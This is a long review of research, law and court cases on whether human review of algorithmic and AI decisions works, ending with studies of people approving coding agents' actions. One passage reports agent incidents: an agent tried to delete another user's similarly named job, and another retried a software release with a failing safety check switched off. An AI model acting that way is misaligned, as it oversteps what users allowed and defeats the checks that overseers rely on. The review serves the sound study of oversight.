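In the United States, the legal duties of human review depend on the sector and the state. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to arrange human oversight for "high-impact" uses of AI, but leaves them to decide what oversight suits each use.

Health insurance has stricter rules. When a private insurer running a Medicare plan wants to refuse care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another professional with suitable expertise must review the refusal. Since 2024, federal rules have also required these insurers to base their decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare has explained that an algorithm may assist with that assessment but cannot replace it. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, reserves decisions on medical necessity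 for licensed professionals. Neither the federal rules nor the California law sets a minimum review time per case.

California's privacy regulations contain a test close to the British one. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside them, a business needs a reviewer who can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

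### Green's survey of 41 policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance, court rulings and software manuals. Twenty of them restrict decisions made by a machine alone, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep discretion, and ten of those concern American tools that score defendants or families for risk. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input, but Green found that none of them defines the word precisely. Green also found no policy that required an agency to test how people work with an algorithm before adopting it.

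Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and their departures are harsher when the defendant is Black. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its output can make people trust wrong advice more. A deeper problem, Green argues, is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then relies on the same staff to recognise its mistakes. But Green also cites a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff managed to override many of the tool's errors.

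The second objection is that a review requirement makes a faulty tool look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because there is no reason to use the score if it may not alter a sentence, and if it may, the court's concerns about its accuracy remain unresolved.

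Human review can also shift blame from the people who sell or adopt a system to the people who check its outputs. After Detroit police arrested a Black man on a false facial recognition match, the software vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead, with two stages. In the first, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm in a written report. Some uses would be off limits, and the more a decision depends on individual judgement, the weaker the case for an algorithm. If the plan includes human review, the agency would need experimental evidence that reviewers can do the work and that decisions improve. Ideally, the experiments would test laypeople first and then the staff who will do the reviewing. In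 the second stage, the report would be published, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it before the agency could use the algorithm. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments similarly need the city council's approval to use surveillance technology.

One reply to Green is that the problem is vague mandates, and a regulator can write a specific one and test it. The British draft shows that a regulator can specify timing and authority. A law could go further and require a deployer to plant known errors, report how often reviewers catch them and how often they wrongly override the system, and stop relying on review if the results are poor. Green would accept part of this, since Green lists some designs worth testing, such as making staff record their own judgement before they see the algorithm's. Laux and Ruschemeier similarly want the technical standards under the AI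 Act to refer to current research on automation bias.

The reply seems right about Green's first objection, since whether people can review a given tool is an empirical question and the answer will differ from tool to tool. The reply has less force against the second objection. A well-tested reviewer can correct a wrong facial match but does nothing for residents who object to the police scanning their faces at all. Green points out that better review would make it harder for that objection to succeed. Public approval has its own difficulties, and Green concedes that getting people to take part in such decisions remains an open problem.

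### Courts on token review

A dispute about human review normally reaches a court only after someone has suffered a loss, learned that a computer was involved and found the means to sue. When reviewers correct errors, no case results. Court records therefore over-represent failures and are much better evidence of what judges will accept as review than of how often review fails.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score for how likely a person is to repay. After a bank refused someone a loan, the agency declined to explain the score in detail, arguing in part that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The judges worried about a gap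 in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and the agency would not have to explain it if it had made no decision. They left the German court to decide whether national law authorised the scoring.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a human reviewer after the score. If the city's caseworkers stopped payments on nearly every application with a high risk score, a court could treat the score as the decision, regardless of the written procedure. The Court did not say how often a reviewer has to depart from a score, and no percentage could settle the question, because someone who agrees with an accurate tool 98% of the time may be reviewing carefully.

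Uber closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal for suspected fraud and maintained that members of its risk team had made the decisions. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that its staff played much more than a symbolic part. The drivers had also had no chance to give their side. Uber continued to insist that people had reviewed the cases. The judgment does not establish how Uber treated other drivers, but it shows that a company may have to produce evidence of what its reviewers did. In a related case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court held that the fraud scores and earnings profiles Ola assigned to drivers were automated decisions that it had to explain.

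### Bulk denials by American health insurers

In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, which checked whether Cigna covered a test or procedure for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off on refusals in batches. According to internal records the reporters obtained, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting software rather than AI, that it sped up payment for routine, inexpensive services, and that nobody went without care because the review came after treatment.

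Patients sued Cigna in California that July, alleging that it had broken its promise to have a doctor decide whether care was medically necessary. A federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead in 2025, which means only that the allegations in that part, if true, would support a claim.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient would need care after leaving hospital. Families who sued in November 2023 allege that the company stopped paying for care based on the estimate, against doctors' advice, and pressed employees to keep patients' stays close to the estimated length. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that medical staff make coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed the breach of contract claims to proceed.

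The families also allege that the tool is wrong 90% of the time. This figure is based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and very few patients appeal. Those who do probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the error rate across all denials could be far lower. In 2024, a Senate subcommittee used company documents to find that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This is better evidence that refusals increased, since it covers requests whether or not anyone appealed, but it does not show how many refusals were wrong or whether the tool caused the rise.

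### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can take the blame when an automated system fails, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is an imperfect example of this pattern. An Uber test car driving itself at night struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, on the loop, to watch the system and take over if needed. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and kept changing its prediction of her path. Uber had switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency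 braking while Uber's own system was driving. It had also programmed that system to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms.

The safety driver was looking down at a phone until about a second before the collision. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the driver with negligent homicide the following year, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

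The investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and thought that an attentive driver could probably have avoided it. But they also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about automation complacency, the drop in attention that Bainbridge had described in 1983. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The driver had no power to change this and had to watch the road alone for hours in a car that usually drove itself without trouble.

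## Experiments on people reviewing AI recommendations

Experimenters know the right answer to every case they set, so they can count how many wrong recommendations people reject and how many correct ones they override, which courts and investigators can rarely do. In most of these experiments, people who see an AI's recommendation decide better than people who don't. On average, though, they do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better.

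### Better than people alone, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, roughly as a caseworker does with a flagged file.

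To compare tasks as different as reading X-rays and predicting house prices, the researchers used Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary, with a correction for small samples:

g ≈ (average of person and AI together − average of the better one alone) / standard deviation

If accuracy had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a g of −0.23 would mean the combination scored 2.3 points lower. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

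Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone (pooled g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people alone (g = +0.64). In one of the experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time when they saw the AI's advice and made the final decision. The AI alone was right 73% of the time.

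The relevant comparison depends on why a person is involved in the decision. If the law reserves the decision for a caseworker, the city wants to know whether the tool improves on the caseworker's own judgement. The +0.64 result is encouraging here, although the researchers found signs that journals favoured positive results on this comparison. A city that adds a caseworker to catch the tool's mistakes needs to know whether the two together do better than the tool alone.

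The results also depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), though still better than people alone. The team that ran the hotel experiment also asked people to classify photographs of birds, using the same interface and an AI with the same 73% accuracy. People were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but they did not test this explanation.

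The split supports Green's doubts about asking staff to correct an algorithm that outperforms them. But most of these experiments measured overall accuracy, which counts every error equally, and Vaccaro and colleagues point out that some rare errors in radiology and bail decisions can be extremely harmful.

The average is a poor guide to any particular workplace, because results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. They depended partly on the task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, as most reviewers do, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the estimated effect was positive (g = 0.19) but too imprecise to rule out no effect.

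The average might also have changed as AI improved. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two, the people or the AI, did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the results included the AI's score when working alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

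### Do people get the chance to learn?

Reviewers have little to learn from if they never find out which recommendations were wrong. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked whether the 74 studies behind the 2024 meta-analysis gave participants outcome feedback, meaning the correct answer after each case. Only 10 did. A typical experiment was one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback.

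The reanalysis compared the combination with the better of person and AI, as before:

| Experimental conditions | Results | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

The largest difference is between the last two rows. When the AI explained its recommendations but participants never learned the right answers, people and the AI together clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. When participants also got feedback, the combination tended to do better. Berger and colleagues estimate a 97% probability that feedback is associated with better results when the AI gives explanations. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. They interpret this to mean that explanations help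 people only if experience can teach them when the AI is reliable.

That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Both intervals for studies with feedback include zero, and the figure of 0.30 comes from just 24 results. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback and others not to, so the comparison is between studies that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Berger and colleagues added each of the characteristics that Vaccaro's team had recorded to the analysis, one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change. With only ten feedback studies, this check cannot rule out some other cause.

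In three studies with records of each case, Berger and colleagues found that participants came to follow a better-performing AI more closely when they had informative signals about its performance. This raises the combined score by reducing wrongful overrides, but it doesn't show that participants became better at catching the AI's errors.

### Biased recommendations

An AI can be accurate overall and still disadvantage a group, and lawmakers often expect a human reviewer to prevent this. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested that expectation with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. For loan repayment,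 they received a sum of money that tripled, then decided how much to give back.

The researchers used these results to train two kinds of model to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, which the "fair" AI did not, and it strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI, and earned money according to how an applicant they chose had performed. Those who had an AI knew which kind it was.

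Professionals without an AI slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. With the fair AI, this preference disappeared. With the generic AI, choices shifted towards men and against Italians. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes this result as discrimination against women. The longer report's detailed results are milder, showing that men faced less discrimination than before and that the preference for women reversed among male professionals. The reviewers did not filter out the generic AI's bias. The fair AI did not remove all of the reviewers' own bias, since German professionals still favoured Germans.

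The professionals often went against the AI's recommendations. Even when it strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored it. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, and rated the two as equally fair.

The bankers also gained almost nothing from the AI's advice. Those with the generic AI earned an average of 110 points, compared with 109 for those without an AI. They would have earned 120 by following every recommendation, though this may overstate what they lost because the researchers did not test the models on fresh applicants. In this experiment, human review reduced the benefit of the AI's advice and still let through some of its bias.

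Participants in an American experiment followed the AI much more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 528 people online and analysed 1,526 decisions about who should get an interview for jobs ranging from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. In each decision, participants had four minutes to pick three of five male candidates. Four had about equally good résumés, two of them White and two from another group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and the fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who picked three qualified candidates had to take two from one group and one from the other.

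For high-status jobs, participants without AI advice gave White candidates two of the three places 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. Wilson and colleagues also tested a more realistic bias, based on how real language models behave. That AI favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor often shifted their choices towards them.

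The 90% figure measures how often one group got the extra place, so it makes the effect on each candidate look larger than it was. A White candidate's chance of an interview rose from about 75% to 95%, while a Black, Asian or Hispanic candidate's fell from about 75% to 55%. This is still a large disparity, because the lower chance is only 58% of the higher one, far below the 80% threshold in the earlier hiring example.

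A reviewer who chooses the recommended candidate from four equally good ones makes no mistake in any single case, and will find nothing to correct even after reading the résumés carefully. The bias appears only in the totals, as it did with the 60 flags in one district, and none of the participants saw the totals.

Kyra Wilson, who led the American study, concluded in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people accept an AI's bias unless it is obvious. The European results suggest that making the bias obvious is not enough, because the professionals had been warned and could see the AI give men a higher grade than women. The European applicants differed in education, income and interview scores, so the professionals had other grounds for choosing. The American résumés were nearly equal, which left the recommendation as one of the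 few reasons to prefer one applicant over another. Neither team tested whether this explains the difference. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies compare the fairness of people, AI and the two together in hiring.

### Doctors with a failing AI

Reviewers may also have to notice when a system they have come to trust stops working properly. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a trial in which 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told all of them that the AI was 96% accurate in validation tests.

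In fact, the researchers had set the AI's verdicts by hand. They were right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half of the physicians saw the AI's verdict before hearing each recording. The other half listened and gave their own verdict, then saw the AI's and could change their answer. Making people judge first is a form of cognitive forcing, techniques that interrupt quick acceptance of an answer and push people to think a case through.

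The physicians' final accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of recordings to 58% in the last. In the first block the AI alone would have scored 90%, so the physicians must have overturned nearly a tenth of its correct verdicts. In the later blocks they did better than the AI, because it was wrong so often. Their break-even point, as in the earlier arithmetic, was therefore an AI error rate somewhere between 10% and 40%. But in those later blocks they did worse than physicians who listened without the AI's verdict.

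Judging before seeing the AI's verdict did not help. In the last block, where every correct answer meant rejecting the AI's verdict, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's verdict first. The initial verdicts of those who judged first were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so they had not lost their skill, but they gave up correct answers after seeing the AI disagree.

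The participants' confidence in their own verdicts fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led them to doubt themselves instead of the system. This was reasonable given what they had been told, since someone who is right 80% of the time should usually defer to a system that is right 96% of the time. But they failed to notice that the figure no longer applied. Only six of the 48 mentioned declining reliability without a prompt, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

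The trial is stronger evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm. With 24 people in each group and wide differences between individuals, chance could explain the gap in the last block alone, although a substantial benefit there is unlikely given the same numbers. In that block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of the sound waves from a different recording to give the physicians an extra clue, so confusion over the mismatch may partly explain the results. Also, few real systems go from 90% to complete failure in 40 cases.

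### Remedies tested in the laboratory

Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation, a form of cognitive forcing, has worked in other settings. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces cognitive forcing to checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" in medicine and aviation, and describes earlier experiments in which it reduced over-reliance on AI more than ordinary explanations did. Users often found the most effective versions the most frustrating.

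*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports another failure besides the heart-sound trial. In an experiment with 373 people, three forcing methods did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in assessments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The methods helped least among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

Committing to an answer first makes a person look at the case, so it should help when reviewers are inattentive. The physicians had looked at the cases and often had the right answer, but then deferred to the AI. A running count of how often their first answers disagreed with the AI's might have helped them more. An organisation that records first answers can keep this count and investigate the system if disagreement suddenly rises. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor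 many cases at once.

The evidence that explanations help people review AI recommendations is weak. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on the combined performance of people and AI. Their 2026 analysis links explanations to larger improvements over people working alone, but it compares different experiments, so it does not establish that explanations caused the improvements. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. For example, if a summary of a benefits claim points to the line on the payslip where the AI found the wage, a caseworker can see within seconds that it misread a monthly figure as weekly. A note that income weighed heavily in the risk score would not let the caseworker spot the error that quickly.

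*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a similar contrast in earlier research. Explanations made people trust both correct and incorrect suggestions, while sources encouraged them to accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones. People may also fail to act on a fault that an explanation reveals, as the European hiring and lending experiment showed.

Showing reviewers the AI's confidence had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis, although it might be expected to direct their attention to the doubtful cases. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that beginning an answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but..." makes people less likely to accept an error, though the effect depends on the exact wording.

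People can also misuse the information an AI gives them. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes an experiment with hundreds of professional radiologists and an AI that outperformed about three-quarters of them. On average, radiologists with the AI did no better than those without it. They gave its predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated its predictions as separate evidence, although these were often based on the same information the radiologists had used, and this made their performance worse when the AI was uncertain. Confidence displays can also mislead people when a system malfunctions, because it may report high confidence in wrong answers.

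The evidence on training is limited. Some participants in the American hiring experiment took an implicit association test before they reviewed résumés. This timed sorting exercise, common in workplace bias training, measures how readily people associate a racial group with high or low status. Participants who took it first chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job about 13 percentage points more often. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but no single comparison was. The shift varied with the status of the job but not detectably with the AI's recommendation, so the test may have changed participants' own leanings without making them better at resisting the AI. Previous experience of hiring, or knowledge of AI in hiring, made no clear difference.

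The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues makes feedback look more promising, but many reviewers could not easily get it. A bank does not learn whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, and an employer never sees how a rejected candidate would have done the job. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained about this lack of feedback and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The planted errors that Yin and colleagues proposed could also supply quick feedback, since the employer already knows the answer. Auditing a sample of decisions could supply feedback too, but with a delay. The experiments on biased advice and failing AI did not test either method.

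Another approach is to give the person and the AI different tasks. In the 2024 meta-analysis, only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the work in advance. The average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In the larger 2026 analysis, dividing the work was also associated with better results. A city could have the tool extract figures from payslips and caseworkers judge whether an applicant's circumstances justify an exception. The caseworkers would no longer check the figures, so the city would need another way to find misread payslips.

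### What laboratory tasks leave out

AI errors are far more common in laboratory experiments than in many working systems because researchers need participants to encounter them. If an AI were wrong in 0.5% of cases, only about one participant in seven would see an error in a session of 30 cases. Participants who have just seen the AI fail may stay alert, whereas a caseworker who has approved hundreds of correct outputs in a row has much less reason to expect an error in the next one. Laboratory results could therefore overestimate how often reviewers catch errors in reliable systems. Sessions are also too short for participants to lose skills in the way Bainbridge described, or to gain the familiarity with a system that comes from months of use.

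Other omissions from the experiments may make reviewers look worse than they are. The physicians had a recording and a few facts about the patient, but no vital signs and no chance to do an examination. In real work, a caseworker can telephone an applicant or an employer. The recruiters and bankers, most of whom had at least three years' experience, had to predict how well strangers would add up numbers or whether they would return money in a game, so their professional knowledge was of little use. Without an AI, they chose no better than chance. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people recruited through online task platforms gained less from AI than other participants did, which is a reason to be cautious about experiments that rely on them.

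It is hard to predict how higher stakes would affect the results. The professionals earned a few euros, and no patient was harmed when a physician missed a heart murmur. Real responsibility might make reviewers more careful, but it might also lead them to follow the AI to protect their careers, if their employer asks for a justification only when they override it.

Participants also worked without managers, targets, or colleagues to consult. In interviews after the European experiment, 13 of the professionals said they represented their employer's point of view, and they showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. Experiments with permission prompts more closely resemble current work with AI agents, but only field trials can show how reviewers behave under a real employer's rules.

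## People approving the actions of AI agents

A caseworker who checks a summary can see the whole output before it affects anyone, but the user of an AI agent often has to judge many small actions one at a time, such as running a command or sending a message. Many coding agents, which write and run software, ask the user for permission before taking an action that could change something. This human-in-the-loop review happens dozens or hundreds of times a day.

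Few of these actions can do lasting damage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers nearly a million actions by agents that customers built on the company's Claude models. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a task of 500 actions would average about four irreversible ones, which the user would have to notice among the rest. The 0.8% figure is rough because a Claude model classified the actions and could not always tell real ones from tests.

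A harmful action can also look like a sensible step. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. When a user told an agent to "cancel my job", it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Another agent failed a safety check while releasing software, so it tried again with the check switched off.

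Permission requests make such mistakes hard to spot because they usually show a command without its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. The paper analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files. Weak review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking permission, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes incidents in which nobody had a chance to review consequential actions because agents finished them without pausing for approval, or faster than anyone could react.

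### A dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users of Claude Code, its coding agent. In this mode, a classifier (a separate AI check) blocks actions that look dangerous and lets the rest proceed without asking the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

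Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Their attention may have faded, which would fit Bainbridge's account of people watching displays where little happens. But the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who read least.

Having a person review the commands that the classifier allowed would have made almost no difference. The classifier let through 116 of the commands, and the testers refused only six of those, so the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

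The 13.6% figure may be too low for ordinary work. The testers had no project of their own to protect and could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment would do real damage. Each saw only one planted command, and Anthropic does not report how often they refused harmless ones. Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product. Even if users guarding their own work refused three times as often, they would still approve most such commands.

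The experiment also left out a real user's main advantage, which is knowing what they meant. In an earlier Anthropic test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. A request to "clean up" some code, for example, does not authorise overwriting its history. Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

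### Requests in plain language

People did much better in an experiment with simpler requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Every request described the action in everyday words. Participants who had to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1% of the actions the tasks required.

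The conditions were easier than in Anthropic's test because overreach made up more than a third of the requests and the whole study took about 11 minutes. Participants refused about 6% of the necessary actions. By the same calculation as before, they would have blocked more necessary actions than overreaching ones if fewer than about 9% of requests had been overreach.

Asking people less often did not help. For a second group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, and their rules and refusals together stopped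 only about 40% of the overreach. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, but the result gives little support to the idea that people will protect themselves by writing rules.

### Usage records

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are safe, and users may reject a safe plan because they want the work done another way. But the difference between the two rates suggests that users engage with a request when they have an opinion about what it proposes. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

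Anthropic also compared harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, so they cannot show that auto mode caused less harm. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged all the harmful sessions, but flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally safe. Users could also choose their mode, and people working on live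 databases may have preferred manual approval because their work was riskier. Anthropic could get a better answer by assigning the mode at random and counting harm in all sessions. The records do show that serious harm sometimes occurs despite manual approval.

Anthropic's February 2026 figures show that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the work (on the loop).

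That is plausible, but the rise has other possible explanations. Users who approve every step have less need to interrupt because they can refuse a step, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The rise is therefore weak evidence about whether experienced users catch more dangerous actions. Anthropic uses these findings to argue against laws that would require a person to approve every action, a position that also benefits its product.

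### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and identified four forms of oversight work:

- Before assigning a task, developers set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete.
- They draft a plan with the agent and split large tasks into pieces that they can test separately.
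- While the agent works, they can watch its log and stop it if it goes wrong.
- Afterwards they review the code, test it and ask for corrections.

The developers rarely watched an agent work, so interruptions may not reflect close monitoring. But the developers mostly gave agents small, quick tasks, and 12 of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did.

Developers also used shortcuts when reviewing finished work. Some checked the plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others treated passed tests as proof the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary for anything odd. Developers also tended to trust agents in areas they themselves knew little about. One had released a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary because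 there is more material than anyone can read. They did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through.

A later experiment, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), measured this for passed tests. It gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a hidden fault but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they found the fault as on those where they missed it.

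The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their earlier solutions performed. This fits the earlier evidence that feedback helps reviewers, but everyone received the feedback, so practice may account for some of the gain.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who did not. The answers are self-reported, but few developers would have a reason to exaggerate this habit. It matters because an agent can leak a password while writing flawless code, and reviewing that code would not reveal the leak.

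### Unable to review, or asked the wrong questions?

This evidence could mean that people cannot do the job. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands, and programmers who could see the whole file missed most of the hidden faults. People also gain little from checking carefully when nearly every request is harmless. This is the contracting paradox again, except that the user's own time is at stake instead of an employer's money.

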